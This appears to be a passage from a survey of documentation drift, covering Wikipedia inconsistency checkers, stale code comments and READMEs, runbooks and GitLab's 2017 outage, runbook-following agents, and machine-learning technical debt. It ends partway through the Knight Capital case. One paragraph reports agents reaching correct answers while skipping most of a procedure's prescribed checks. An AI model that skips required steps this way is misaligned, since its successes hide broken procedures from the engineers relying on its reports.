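About half of CLAIRE's flags in the random sample were false alarms. To measure its accuracy on difficult cases, the researchers collected 955 claims for which a simpler program had found a possible contradiction, and had people check each one. About a third were contradicted. On the half set aside for testing, CLAIRE was right 69.3% of the time, whereas always answering "consistent" would have scored 59%. CLAIRE's AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen contradicted claim than to a randomly chosen consistent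 one, was 75.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. That was only about two points better than a program that ran one search and asked the model for a verdict.

The language models in these tests date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably do better, but some of the errors come from the task itself. CLAIRE mistakenly flagged differences due to rounding and claims that were true at different times. The second mistake is closely related to the bad merge of tips A and B. Wikipedia's text may make the date clear, but the date can get lost when a program cuts the text into short claims, and two true statements then seem to conflict. People also found some of the judgements difficult. If one article gives a city's population as 4.8 million and another as 5 million, whether they contradict each other depends on how much rounding is acceptable, and the researchers had to write guidelines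 for such cases.

Semnani and colleagues also tested CLAIRE with eight experienced Wikipedia editors, as a browser extension that highlights suspicious claims. Each editor spent half an hour looking for inconsistencies in one article with the extension, and half an hour on a different article with any other tools they liked, including search engines and chatbots. They found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with the extension. The group was small, and the researchers chose articles they knew contained several inconsistencies, so the gain on a typical article could be quite different.

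The editors complained mainly about speed, false alarms and the interface. One was impressed that the extension had displayed 126 inconsistencies within a few minutes. The researchers' hired annotators took 6.5 minutes to check each claim, with the evidence already laid out for them. At that pace, an editor would need nearly 14 hours to work out which of the 126 inconsistencies were real, and would then have to consult the original sources to find out which of the two statements was wrong in each case.

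## Comments and READMEs that fall behind the code

Somebody who doubts a software document can usually compare it with the code, and researchers have done this for thousands of projects. They have mostly studied comments and READMEs. Comments are notes inside the code that programmers write for each other and the computer ignores. A README is a file that introduces a project and usually explains how to install and use it.

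### Engineers who use documents they don't trust

*How Software Engineers Use Documentation* (Lethbridge, Singer and Forward, 2003) draws on interviews at 13 workplaces, observation at a telecommunications company, and a survey. The survey's respondents were 48 software professionals, from junior developers to project leaders (Forward and Lethbridge, *Qualities of Relevant Software Documentation*). Of the 45 who answered the relevant questions, 68% agreed that documentation is always outdated, and 81% agreed that it can still be useful.

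The two answers are compatible because people consult documents for different purposes. In the survey, 61% found the available documentation effective for learning a system, but only 32% found it effective for looking up details. The interviewed engineers trusted descriptions of a system's overall structure more than detailed ones. An account of how the billing code communicates with the warehouse code can stay accurate even after a hundred functions are renamed, but errors in it may be harder to notice.

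Engineers may tolerate outdated documents partly because they seldom open them. The researchers logged 357 events while watching engineers work at the telecommunications company, and only 12 of these (3%) involved consulting documentation.

### Whether comments change when the code does

*Do code and comments co-evolve?* (Fluri, Würsch and Gall, 2007) examined the histories of three open-source programs and reported that 97% of comment changes happened in the same revision as the associated code change. The figure doesn't show how well comments keep up with code overall, because it covers only comments that somebody updated and leaves out every code change after which nobody touched the comment.

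In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Code-Comment Inconsistencies*, Wen, Nagy and colleagues (2019) analysed 3.3 million commits (recorded sets of changes) from 1,500 popular Java projects. For each change to a method (a named block of code that does one job), they checked whether the same commit also changed a related comment. It changed the method's own comments in 7% of cases and the comment on the class (the larger unit that contains the method) in 13%. They did not count how often both happened, so the share of method changes accompanied by either kind of comment change is between 13% and 20%.

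Both results can be true. If 15 out of 100 code changes lead to a new comment, and developers always write it immediately, then every comment change is prompt, but 85 code changes have no comment change.

Wen and colleagues point out that those 85 are not necessarily mistakes, since a developer can make a method faster without changing anything its comment describes. But they did find comments that should have changed. In bitcoinj, a Bitcoin library, a developer corrected the misspelt name of a setting, which had stopped connection timeouts from working, but left the wrong name in a comment's example, where other programmers could copy it. In Apache Groovy, a file still displayed the project's old licence four years after the project had switched to a new one.

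### How many comments are wrong, and whether bugs follow

Xu, Wahab and colleagues (2025), in *DocPrism*, estimated how many comments contradict the code. They sampled 1,991 documented functions from 20 popular projects in four programming languages, had a language model compare each function with its description, and checked the flagged ones by hand. The model flagged 17% of the functions, and 63% of those flags were correct, so at least about 11% of the functions contradicted their documentation. The true share is probably higher, because nobody checked the functions that the model passed.

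With ordinary prompts, the model flagged more than 90% of functions, largely because their comments left out details. Comments are supposed to leave out details, and developers would soon ignore a checker that flagged nearly everything. To reduce the number of flags, the researchers had the model sort the problems it found by type, then discarded the omissions.

When a comment contradicts the code, either could be wrong. According to a comment in Hoppscotch, a tool for testing web services, one function returns the highest index plus one, but the function returns the index without adding anything. In 2007, a checker called iComment found 60 contradictions in Linux, Mozilla, Wine and Apache. According to *Investigating the Impact of Code Comment Inconsistency on Bug Introducing* (Radmanesh, Imani and colleagues, 2024), 33 were bugs in the code and 27 were bad comments. A program that automatically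 rewrote comments to match the code would have documented those 33 bugs as if they were correct behaviour.

Radmanesh and colleagues also looked for a link between inconsistent comments and new bugs. They sampled commits from eight Apache projects, about half of which had introduced bugs. They compared the code after each commit with versions from the preceding seven days, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the comments on altered methods still matched. Of the cases with an inconsistent comment, 60% belonged to a bug-introducing commit, compared with 50% of the rest, an odds ratio of 1.52. (Another set of totals in the article gives 1.42.) With a 14-day window the ratio fell to 1.14, and in one project the seven-day association was reversed.

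The researchers conclude that inconsistencies contribute to bugs, but their study design cannot rule out that bugs create the inconsistencies. Suppose a comment correctly says that a function adds one, and a commit accidentally removes the addition. The commit creates both the bug and the inconsistency, and the comment has misled nobody. Developers in a hurry might also both write bugs and neglect comments. An earlier study of FreeBSD, PostgreSQL and Eclipse found that information about comment updates helped to predict future bugs, but haste could explain that result too. The most direct evidence is two outdated comments in Mozilla that, according to iComment's developers, caused bugs in later versions.

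### Finding names that have disappeared

READMEs are further from the code than comments are, so a developer is less likely to see the relevant sentence while editing. Tan, Wagner and Treude (2022), in *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation*, built a consistency checker called DOCER for READMEs and wiki pages. It looks for names of functions, variables and other code elements that have vanished from the code:

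1. Extract everything in the document that looks like a code element, using patterns of characters. For example, writers often put such names between backticks.
2. Retrieve the code as it was when somebody last edited the document, and count the exact matches for each name. If the name is a file path, an existing file with that path counts as a match.
3. Count the matches in the current code.
4. Flag the name if the earlier count was above zero and the current count is zero.

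Say the invented online shop has this README, which somebody last edited in March:

```
Call `refund_order` to refund a customer.
Call `cancel_order` to cancel within 30 days.
Set `MAX_ITEMS` to limit the size of a basket.
Prices are in `src/prices.py`.
```

Since March, a developer has renamed `refund_order` to `issue_refund`, and another has shortened the cancellation period to 14 days. Nobody ever built the `MAX_ITEMS` setting.

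| Name | Matches in March | Matches now | DOCER's result | Is the line correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `refund_order` | 3 | 0 | Flagged | No, stale |
| `cancel_order` | 2 | 2 | Not flagged | No, stale |
| `MAX_ITEMS` | 0 | 0 | Not flagged | No, wrong from the start |
| `src/prices.py` | 1 | 1 | Not flagged | Yes |

DOCER catches one of the three errors, and it could easily miss that one too. If somebody corrects a typo in the README after the renaming, the earlier count comes from code that no longer contains `refund_order`, so both counts are zero. A more computationally intensive version of the analysis avoids this by searching the project's whole history for any earlier match.

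Tan and colleagues ran DOCER on the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub. Of the 918 in which it could match at least one name to the code, 265 (28.9%) had at least one outdated reference. Only 3.9% of all references were outdated, but the more references a project has, the more likely it is that at least one is outdated. In the history analysis, which covered 800 of the projects, 82.3% had contained an outdated reference at some point.

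The outdated references that nobody had fixed had been wrong for 4.7 years on average. Among those that were eventually fixed, nearly half had been outdated for less than a month, although some of these fixes were developers restoring code they had temporarily deleted. Maintainers seem to correct a reference fairly soon or leave it for years.

### What maintainers did when researchers told them

Tan and colleagues told the maintainers of 15 active Google projects about 19 outdated references. Four projects responded positively, four said the reports were false alarms, and seven had not answered when the researchers wrote their article. Maintainers fixed five of the references. One was in hs-portray, where the README still used the name `prettyShow` for a function since renamed `showPortrayal`.

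The false alarms show that documentation can be correct even when a name it mentions is missing from the code. One project had removed an installation option from its own code, but users with several versions of Python still needed it. Another project's code no longer contained the full name `text_out` but still supported the feature. Change logs also cause false alarms because they are supposed to mention things that no longer exist.

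A newer checker was better received. Baek, Krampf and Pradel (2026), in *READU*, reported 66 errors to six popular projects, most with a proposed correction. Maintainers of Linux, Spring Boot and TensorFlow confirmed all 44 errors reported to them and had fixed 26 by the time of writing. The other three projects did not reply, and two of them, Ollama and AutoGPT, accounted for about 80% of the errors READU found in its main test.

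### Updating text and code together

Chromium's *Documentation Best Practices* tells the browser's developers to change documentation in the same commit as the code. Google reports in its book on software engineering that its most successful documentation efforts have treated documentation like code and made it part of engineers' usual workflow. The person who changes the code knows what has changed, and a reviewer can ask whether the README needs updating.

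The evidence for this rule is consistent but indirect. Lethbridge and colleagues found that engineers continually updated documents only when doing so was part of the process for completing a change request. The 97% that Fluri and colleagues report suggests that a comment not updated at the first opportunity may not be updated soon. None of these researchers compared similar teams with and without the rule.

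DOCER found outdated references in only 5.4% of Google's own projects, a smaller share than among the most popular projects. Tan and colleagues think the difference is due to size, since Google's projects have a median size of 1.5 mebibytes, against 32 for the popular ones. The gap is much narrower for individual references, of which 2.7% were outdated in Google's projects and 3.9% in the popular ones.

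### Checking every pull request

A rule is easy to forget, so some teams add an automatic check. Tan, Wagner and Treude (2023), in *Wait, wasn't that code here before?*, turned DOCER into a tool that runs on every pull request (a proposed change that colleagues can review before it joins the main code). In the shop's case, it would post a comment listing `refund_order` before anyone accepted the renaming. Developers can list names such as `text_out` as exceptions so that the same false alarm does not return.

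Baek and colleagues tested DOCER and READU on 6,000 recent commits from their six projects. DOCER found no real errors and raised three false alarms, while READU found 244 real errors and raised 81 false alarms. READU differs from DOCER mainly in using language models to interpret the text. A quick filter discards commits that probably don't affect any documentation. One agent then compares the documents with the code, and another compares them with the outside world, for example by testing whether a download link works. A final step removes weak or duplicate alerts. Running READU cost less than a cent per commit.

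DOCER did badly because names that no longer exist in the code are only a small part of the problem. The largest group of errors, 81 of the 244, misdescribed what the program did. One README gave a fixed setting of 30 steps for generating an image, when the program's default was 9. Another 63 errors concerned things outside the project, such as dead links, and 48 left out new features. All but 16 of the errors were outside the project's main README, in guides and other documents that maintainers may rarely open.

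Some of READU's false alarms could also help a team clean up old errors. In 32 of the 81 cases, the documentation did seem to be wrong, but the error was older than the commit under review. But no trial has yet shown that projects which run such a check for a year end up with better documentation, and they may not if developers get used to dismissing the alerts.

### Generating text and running the examples

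Documentation generators such as Javadoc read the code and produce reference pages that list each function with its inputs and outputs. If the team regenerates the pages after every change, the names will always match the code, but the explanations can still become outdated because the generator copies them from comments. The contradictions that Xu and colleagues found were in comments of this kind.

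A writer can also point to the code instead of copying from it. Wen and colleagues describe a comment in Apache Groovy that listed the supported Java versions as 1.7, 1.6, 1.5 and 1.4. A developer replaced the list with a link to the code that defines the allowed values, so the comment no longer needs an update when the versions change. This works for facts that are already readable in the code.

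Examples can double as tests. Python comes with a tool called doctest, which finds examples in documentation, runs them and compares the results with the printed ones. The shop could document a function that deducts a fee from a refund like this:

```
>>> refund_total(1250, fee=50)
1200
```

If someone changes the function to ignore the fee, it returns 1250 and the test fails. Lethbridge and colleagues found that engineers kept test cases up to date, which they attribute to the tests' simple structure and obvious usefulness. An example that runs as a test has both advantages.

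The comparison by Baek and colleagues also suggests that running instructions finds errors that reading them misses. A general-purpose coding agent found 34 errors that READU and a third tool had missed, and 22 of them were faulty usage instructions, often ones that the agent could try out. But an example can run and still be wrong. The misspelt setting in bitcoinj had been in working code, so an example that used it might well have run without an error. To catch the mistake, a test would have had to check that a slow connection timed out.

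### Reasons and conventions

Suppose a comment in the shop's code reads, "Wait two seconds before retrying, because the payment provider blocks faster requests." A checker can confirm that the program waits two seconds, but not that the provider still blocks faster requests. The provider may have lifted the restriction years ago. That change would not produce a commit in the shop's repository, so it would not trigger a check that runs on commits. An agent with internet access might find a published policy, but not an agreement made over the phone.

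Reasons can also be missing altogether. Wen and colleagues describe a variable in the Apache Cassandra database that a developer named `nulls` in 2015. Nobody added a comment explaining the name until 2017. Before then, comparing the documentation with the code would not have revealed the reason. In other projects, when a code change made the stated reason for a design obsolete, developers deleted the comment.

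When much of the existing code breaks a convention, such as the ban on MUI in one project's instruction file, the rule may still be in force or the team may have abandoned it. A checker can count the files that follow the rule and those that break it, but only the team can decide whether it still wants the rule.

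## Runbooks that fail when an incident comes

Programmers see a comment whenever they edit the code around it, but a runbook can sit unopened for months, until something breaks at night and the engineer on call needs it. By then, colleagues may have upgraded the database, replaced a dashboard or changed who can log in to which server, often without a commit that could trigger a check. The engineer then discovers, while customers are waiting, that a step no longer works.

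If a runbook has a 5% chance (an invented figure) of being broken by some change each month, and nobody tests it, the chance that it still works after *n* months is 0.95^*n*, or 86% after three months and 54% after a year. The odds during an incident are probably worse, because a single change can break both the system and the runbook. If a new version of the payment software crashes, for example, the runbook may still describe how to restart the old one. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Google's book on site reliability engineering (the company's term for having software engineers run its services), attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system.

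Microsoft had more than 50,000 runbooks, which it calls troubleshooting guides, when Shetty, Bansal and colleagues studied how engineers used them in *AutoTSG* (2022). In four months of incident records, engineers opened about 4,800 different guides, just over half of them in only one incident each. The records may not cover every incident, but most guides probably went unused for months at a time.

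### Google's estimate of faster recovery

An engineer who has just woken up has little time to work out how an unfamiliar system fits together, so Google recommends thinking through the best responses ahead of time and recording them in a playbook. According to the chapter, this produces "roughly a 3x improvement" in mean time to repair compared with "winging it", which would presumably shorten a 90-minute outage to about 30 minutes.

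The chapter introduces this estimate with the words "we have found" and gives no data or method. Its author founded site reliability engineering at Google and had no doubt seen many incidents. However, the estimate covers the effect of thinking through failures in advance as well as writing the playbook, and a team that has done that thinking may recover faster even if nobody opens the playbook. Google's engineers also rehearse incidents, so some of the improvement may come from practice. Strömberg, in *The anatomy of a great playbook entry*, repeats the figure and says it matches his experience, but this is only another practitioner's impression.

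Shetty and colleagues found that severe incidents at Microsoft took about 13 hours to mitigate on average if an engineer had opened a guide, and about 19 hours otherwise, a ratio of roughly 1.5. (For the most severe category, they give 36 hours with a guide and 2 without, but they also say that guides went with shorter times, so they presumably swapped the two figures.) *FixItFlow* (Unnikrishnan, Goel and colleagues, 2026) reports a ratio of about 2.3, also at Microsoft. Neither comparison shows that the guides saved the time, because teams tend to write guides for problems that recur, and engineers can probably fix a familiar problem faster with or without a guide.

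### GitLab's outage of 31 January 2017

GitLab.com hosts software projects and the discussions around them. In early 2017 its database ran on a primary server, which handled all the work, and a secondary server, which continuously copied the primary and could take over if it failed. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes how the company lost the data on both.

That evening, what looked like a surge of spam overloaded the database. A background job added to the load by deleting the account and data of a GitLab employee, whom a troll had reported for abuse. By about 23:00 UTC, the secondary had fallen so far behind that the primary had already discarded the records the secondary needed to catch up. The engineers had to rebuild the secondary by hand, emptying its data directory and then running `pg_basebackup` to copy everything from the primary.

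`pg_basebackup` hung without printing anything useful. After a few tries it gave an error about a limit on connections. When the engineers raised the limit, the database would not restart because of another setting, which had been far too high for almost a year without causing trouble. They corrected that too, and `pg_basebackup` still hung. The program normally prints nothing while it waits for the primary to start sending data. A colleague who was not there that night knew this, but neither GitLab's runbooks nor the program's official documentation explained it clearly.

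At about 23:30, an engineer suspected that the earlier attempts had left files behind and tried to empty the secondary's directory again, but ran the command on the primary by mistake. The engineer stopped it after a second or two. According to GitLab's first incident report, only about 4.5 of some 300 gigabytes were left.

GitLab had four ways of keeping a second copy of its data:

| Method | What the engineers found |
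|---|---|
| Daily export of the database to Amazon's cloud storage | The storage folder was empty |
| Daily snapshot of the database's disk, for filling a test system | It worked, but the latest automatic one was almost 24 hours old |
| Daily disk snapshots in Microsoft's Azure cloud | GitLab had enabled them for its file servers but not its database servers |
| The secondary server | The engineers had already emptied it |

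The export had been failing because it used version 9.2 of the database's export program, while the database was on version 9.6. GitLab's software package chose the version based on the database's files. The export ran on a different server, which had no such files, so the package defaulted to the older version, which stopped with an error. The server sent emails about these errors, but the receiving mail server rejected the emails because they lacked a required signature. As for the Azure snapshots, GitLab had assumed that its other backups were sufficient.

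Luckily, an engineer testing a way to spread the database's load had taken an extra snapshot at 17:20. GitLab restored the site from the test system's copy of it. The copying took around 18 hours because the test system had cheap, slow disks. Everything users had added to the database between 17:20 and 23:30 was lost. (The postmortem's opening paragraphs put the end of this period at midnight.) GitLab estimated the loss at 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 user accounts. The code in people's repositories survived because GitLab stored it separately.

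### Written procedures and exercised procedures

A team has exercised a procedure if someone recently carried it out on a system like the real one and checked the result. GitLab had a procedure for restoring its database from the exports, but nobody regularly tested it. The company explains that nobody was responsible for testing it because the procedure had no owner. GitLab recovered most of the data from a snapshot. It had never intended snapshots for disaster recovery, but it loaded one into its test system every day. The export also started every day, but this didn't count as exercising it because nobody checked the result.

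Here is an invented runbook for the online shop:

```
Restore the orders database
1. Download last night's copy from the `orders-backup` folder.
2. Load it with `scripts/restore.sh`.
3. Check that today's orders are there.
```

A colleague might well approve this, and a consistency checker would confirm that the script exists. Someone who followed the steps would soon see whether the folder was empty, and would probably notice that last night's copy cannot contain today's orders. They would also learn how long the restoration takes, which GitLab discovered during its outage.

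GitLab's postmortem lists 15 follow-up tasks, including automatic tests of restoring the database from a backup, hourly snapshots, better replication runbooks, command prompts that show more clearly which server an engineer is on, and an owner for data durability. GitLab chose to focus on making recovery easy instead of blocking dangerous commands, since a safer delete command would not help if a disk became corrupted. Ten days after the outage, snapshots were hourly, but most of the other tasks were still only planned. The latest export was three days old because exports ran on a secondary server, and GitLab was still rebuilding its secondaries. But this time a public dashboard showed the state of the exports.

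### What is wrong with real troubleshooting guides

GitLab's outage was extreme, but poor documentation delays repairs elsewhere too. *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (Satarin, 2023) summarises a study by Ghosh and colleagues of 152 severe incidents at Microsoft Teams. Problems with documents or procedures held up the repair in 16 of them (10.5%). In another 27.6%, the researchers could not tell what, if anything, had gone wrong with the repair, so the true share may be higher.

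Engineers at Microsoft can rate a guide and leave a comment. Shetty and colleagues sorted 428 of these comments, on 394 guides, by main subject. Missing information accounted for 32%, broken links for 13%, incorrect information for 11% and outdated content for only 6.5%. The last figure probably understates drift. Links usually break because somebody has moved or deleted the target, and an engineer who complains that the steps didn't work may not know whether they ever did. Broken links, incorrect information and outdated content together make up 31% of the comments, and some of the missing information may concern features newer than the guide. The comments can't be used to estimate how many guides are stale, because 86% of them came with a thumbs-down and so they mostly represent complaints.

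For *StepFly*, Mao, Li and colleagues (2025) had two people independently read each of 92 Microsoft guides line by line. Unclear or imprecise instructions made up 37% of the problems they found. Typically, the writer had not described an action or had given a condition without a number, such as "if the delay is too long". Another 27% concerned database queries, often because the writer had left in a fixed value, such as a time range, that the reader should replace. Missing or unexplained data accounted for 20%. The researchers had no category for outdated content, which is hard to recognise without trying the steps.

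Teams had used these guides in many recent incidents, so frequent use had evidently not removed the problems. An engineer who follows a guide every week knows how long "too long" is and has little reason to write it down.

### Agents that follow the guides

An agent running a guide for the first time lacks this background. StepFly, the system that Mao and colleagues built, prepares each guide before an agent uses it:

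1. Engineers revise the guide, with help from a program that flags likely problems.
2. A language model extracts a flowchart of the steps and turns the database queries into templates with blanks for details such as times. Engineers check the flowchart.
3. When an incident arrives, a scheduler follows the flowchart and assigns each step to an agent, along with the results of earlier steps.
4. An engineer reviews the diagnosis before taking any action.

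The researchers tested StepFly on 15 guides and 80 past incidents with known causes. A run counted as a success only if the agent took the correct path through the guide and reached the correct conclusion. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, StepFly succeeded 94% of the time. With the same model, a general-purpose agent system called TaskWeaver succeeded 80% of the time and a simple agent loop 71%.

Experienced engineers had comprehensively revised all 15 guides before the test, and every system used the revised versions, so the 94% success rate is for revised guides. Mao and colleagues do not report how StepFly did with the originals, but they conclude that most guides need substantial work before anyone can automate them. *Intent-based System Design and Operation* (2025) describes a similar limitation of Llexus, another system that turns guides into executable plans.

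Repairs also made a large difference in *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026), although its procedures were for business tasks such as classifying dangerous goods. Schabert and Peters rewrote each procedure to specify the exact tool for every step, the thresholds for decisions and how to handle unusual cases. The success rate of one model, DeepSeek V3.2, rose from 61% to 83%. Adding words such as "MUST" without these details had a negligible effect. They also corrected wrong tool names and faulty branches in some procedures before their main test, so that test also shows what agents can do with repaired text.

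In a task where Schabert and Peters had agents check the details of businesses, 31% to 49% of correct answers, depending on the model, came from runs that had skipped most or all of the prescribed checks. A right answer doesn't show that a procedure works if the agent didn't follow it, so a stale step can go unnoticed through many apparently successful runs. Schabert and Peters then had a program give the agent one step at a time. Across all the tasks, the share of runs that reached a correct answer by skipping the procedure fell from between 2.1% and 4.5%, depending on the model, to at most 0.3%. However, the three more capable models got slightly fewer answers right overall. An agent that sees only the current step cannot look ahead or make up for a mistake in the procedure.

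Microsoft runs a StepFly prototype hundreds of times a week for more than 70 teams. Mao and colleagues report that it has cut the median time to mitigate an incident by about 34%, but they do not explain how they made this comparison, so it is hard to know how much of the reduction is due to StepFly. The system mostly reads logs and measurements, so a stale step is more likely to produce a wrong diagnosis than to damage anything.

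Most comparable systems have similar limits. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines 22 systems that use language models to help run online services. Fourteen only give advice, six can investigate but not change anything, and two can make changes within tight restrictions. Neither of the last two systems' evaluations includes a controlled comparison of outcomes in production.

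### Agents that write the guides

If people have too little time to maintain guides, an agent could write them. FixItFlow drafts guides from engineers' comments on past incidents. It accepts only commands that match an engineer's comment character for character, which prevents the language model from making them up. This ensures that somebody once wrote the command, but not that it still works, so a new guide could already be out of date. Of 26 engineers who rated the results, 62% gave good marks for clarity, 42% for accuracy and 23% for completeness.

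*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) followed a team of eight engineers at Amazon through 17 weeks and 232 support tickets. For the first eight weeks, an agent looked up each new ticket in the runbook and posted an initial assessment. For the remaining nine, it also compared what the engineers had done on each resolved ticket with what the runbook recommended, and suggested edits to the runbook.

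The engineers submitted 28 runbook changes for 77 tickets before the agent began suggesting edits, and 21 changes for 155 tickets afterwards, so they updated the runbook less often both per ticket and per week. The suggestions could still have helped, because the engineers had more tickets in the second period and may already have filled the largest gaps. D'Antonio and Xie conclude that suggestions cannot replace a policy that requires or rewards updates. Infosys's experience with paying for documents is a reason to be careful with rewards.

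Over the 17 weeks, the runbook grew by a third, from 61,392 to 81,858 words. The agent looked for missing text but not for obsolete text, and D'Antonio and Xie acknowledge that the runbook could accumulate outdated advice. Review did stop at least one bad addition, an instruction for engineers to check a log file that did not exist.

### How much detail to include

Some practitioners prefer less detailed runbooks. Rees, in *Why I Hate Our Playbooks*, argues that too much detail makes them hard to maintain and search. Jos Visser, in *The loneliness of the long distance runbook*, argues that runbooks are always out of date unless the environment never changes, and would rather they explain the system and suggest an approach. Gremlin's *Ensuring runbooks are up to date* reports that many teams write in more general terms because they release new versions too often to keep precise steps current.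 All three accounts are based on experience, and Gremlin sells reliability tools.

Their advice conflicts with the results of Schabert and Peters, whose agents needed precise instructions. Experienced engineers can work from an outline, but agents and new colleagues often need exact commands and thresholds, which are also the parts most likely to go stale. A reasonable compromise is to explain the approach in the runbook and move the commands into scripts that the team runs in its normal work.

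### Drills, executable runbooks, owners and review dates

A drill can test the people, the procedure or both. Google's engineers practise responding to incidents in a role-playing exercise called the Wheel of Misfortune. This would reveal confusing instructions, but it could miss an empty backup folder unless somebody runs the commands. The automatic restoration tests that GitLab planned would find the empty folder but would not teach anyone to stay calm. In the earlier example, with a 5% monthly chance of breakage, a full drill every three months would keep the chance that the runbook works above about 86%, if the team fixes whatever it finds. The evidence for drills consists of this kind of reasoning and incidents like GitLab's, not controlled comparisons.

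Shetty and colleagues propose turning guides into executable workflows, which teams could test and review like code. Their program, AutoTSG, sorts the lines of a guide into types, such as database queries and instructions in English, and it did so correctly for 89% of the lines in a sample from 50 guides. This suggests that much of the conversion can be automated, but the researchers did not check whether the converted guides stayed correct over time. GitLab's export was fully automatic and failed without anyone noticing, so somebody still needs to run an executable runbook and check the result.

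Automatic runs leave useful records. One of the guides in the StepFly study checked first for known errors, then for recent code changes, and last for trouble in another service. In past incidents, the last check found the cause about 73% of the time. Engineers in a hurry would want that check sooner, even though nothing in the guide is false.

Evidence for named owners comes mainly from GitLab's diagnosis of its own failure. The diagnosis is plausible, since people easily postpone testing a backup that seems to work when testing is nobody's job. But an owner can also become a bottleneck. In an ACM Queue story about a new engineer on call, the latest script and document are in a colleague's personal folder, where others would have to know to look. A team therefore needs a shared location for its runbooks, a person responsible for them, and a replacement when that person leaves.

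Review dates are easy to set, but there seems to be no good evidence on how well they work. Gremlin recommends adding runbook updates to the checklist for each release, which ties the review to a change in the system, but this is also a vendor's advice. A scheduled review prompts somebody to reread the text, but at GitLab a description of the daily export would have looked fine, and the reviewer would have had to try restoring the database to find the problem.

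## Hidden technical debt in machine learning systems

Engineers can test a runbook by carrying out its steps, and if a step fails, they know where to look. Faults in a machine learning system are harder to trace. Such a system contains a model, a program that has learned from past examples to make predictions. Suppose the invented online shop trains one to estimate how likely each new order is to be fraudulent. The model works out how much weight to give each input, such as the size of the order and the age of the customer's account, without anyone writing down a rule for fraud. If another team changes how it records account ages, the estimates get worse, but no program stops with an error.

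In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google applied Cunningham's metaphor to machine learning systems. They had noticed that these systems are fairly quick and cheap to build but difficult and expensive to maintain. They called the debt hidden because much of it comes from how the parts of a system affect each other, which the usual methods of cleaning up code do not address.

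"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" argues from experience. It contains no measurements, and its acknowledgements credit "accumulated folk wisdom" at Google. It is good evidence that capable engineers kept running into certain problems, but it can't show how common or costly they are. Those problems are still relevant to agents' knowledge stores, because a language model also takes in an instruction file as a whole, and nobody can tell from reading a line how much it affects what the agent does.

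### Inputs and models that affect each other

Sculley and colleagues summarise entanglement as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose the shop starts letting people buy without registering, and records each of them as having an account zero days old. A new account used to be a warning sign, but now many honest customers appear to have one. After retraining, the model gives less weight to account age and more to its other inputs. Its estimates therefore change even for customers with old accounts, whom the new policy did not affect.

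One way to limit entanglement is to train separate models and combine their answers, but then improving one model can make the combined answer worse. Suppose a shop estimates delivery times by averaging the answers of two models, each with a typical error of 10 hours. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel out, and the average has a typical error of about 7.1 hours. An engineer then reduces the first model's error to 9 hours, but in a way that makes its mistakes resemble the second model's (a correlation of 0.5). The typical error of the average rises to √(9² + 10² + 2 × 0.5 × 9 × 10) / 2, or about 8.2 hours.

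A correction cascade begins when a team has a model for one problem and needs one for a slightly different problem. If a fraud model rates gift-card orders ten percentage points too low, the quickest fix is a second model that takes the first one's estimate and learns to add ten points. The team may then add a third model for gift cards bought from abroad. When an engineer corrects the first model, the second still adds ten points, so the estimates for gift cards become too high. The team may therefore leave a known fault in place because fixing it would make the later models wrong. Sculley and colleagues recommend giving the original model the inputs it needs to tell the cases apart, or building a separate model despite the extra work.

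"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" also warns that hidden debt compounds. In a cascade of correction models, each new model makes the first one harder to repair, whereas the problems caused by pyflow's stale test command do not compound.

### Dependencies that nobody keeps track of

The fraud model might write its estimates to a log, and the warehouse team might start using them to pack low-risk orders first, without telling anyone. The warehouse is then an undeclared consumer of the model's output. If the model's maintainers change the scale from 0–1 to 0–100, the warehouse's program will treat nearly every order as high-risk. Sculley and colleagues think undeclared consumers are hard to detect unless the system restricts who can read its output, because engineers with a deadline will use the most convenient signal.

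An unstable data dependency is an input that can change because somebody else maintains the system that produces it. Even correcting an error in the input can harm a model that was trained on the uncorrected data. Suppose a mapping service reports delivery distances in miles instead of kilometres, and a fraud model learns from these figures which distances are unusual. When the service's owners fix the unit, every figure rises by about 60%, and the model starts to flag ordinary orders.

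An underused data dependency is an input that adds little to a model but can still make its predictions go wrong. In the paper's example, a company replaces its product numbers and leaves both the old and the new ones in its model to ease the transition. The model continues to rely on the old numbers for some products. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills them in, and the predictions for those products go wrong. Teams often add such inputs early, then make them redundant by adding better ones. A hurried team may also add a batch of inputs when only some of them help.

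### Feedback loops, old experiments and settings

If a shop cancels every order that its model flags as risky, it never learns which of those orders were legitimate, so the model's past predictions limit the data available for training it later. The shop could reduce this problem by letting through a small random sample of the flagged orders.

In a hidden feedback loop, two systems influence each other through the outside world. One system might choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews. An improvement to the first changes what visitors click on, and the second learns from those clicks. The teams that run the two systems may not know they are connected.

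Abandoned experimental code builds up because engineers often test a new method by adding it to the live program behind a switch. Each experiment takes little work to add, but *n* switches have 2^*n* combinations, or 1,024 for ten switches, and nobody tests them all. Sculley and colleagues say that teams often use only a small subset of these branches and may have abandoned many of the others after one test.

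A mature system's settings can take up more lines than its ordinary code, and engineers often treat them as an afterthought, which creates configuration debt. The paper lists typical facts that constrain the settings. For example, one input was recorded incorrectly from 14 to 17 September, another is missing from data before 7 October, and a third can't be used with a fourth because the system would be too slow. An agent's saved notes could contain similar facts. Each is easy to write down, but anyone who changes the settings has to take all of them into account.

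Numbers chosen by hand can also become outdated even if nobody changes them. Suppose the shop holds back every order with a fraud score above 0.8. If a retrained model gives generally higher scores, the shop will delay many honest customers' orders.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Sculley and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, as a famous example of the damage old code can do. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how Knight lost more than $460 million in one morning. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

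A Knight program called SMARS split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the markets. One of its functions, Power Peg, counted the shares traded so far and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was complete.

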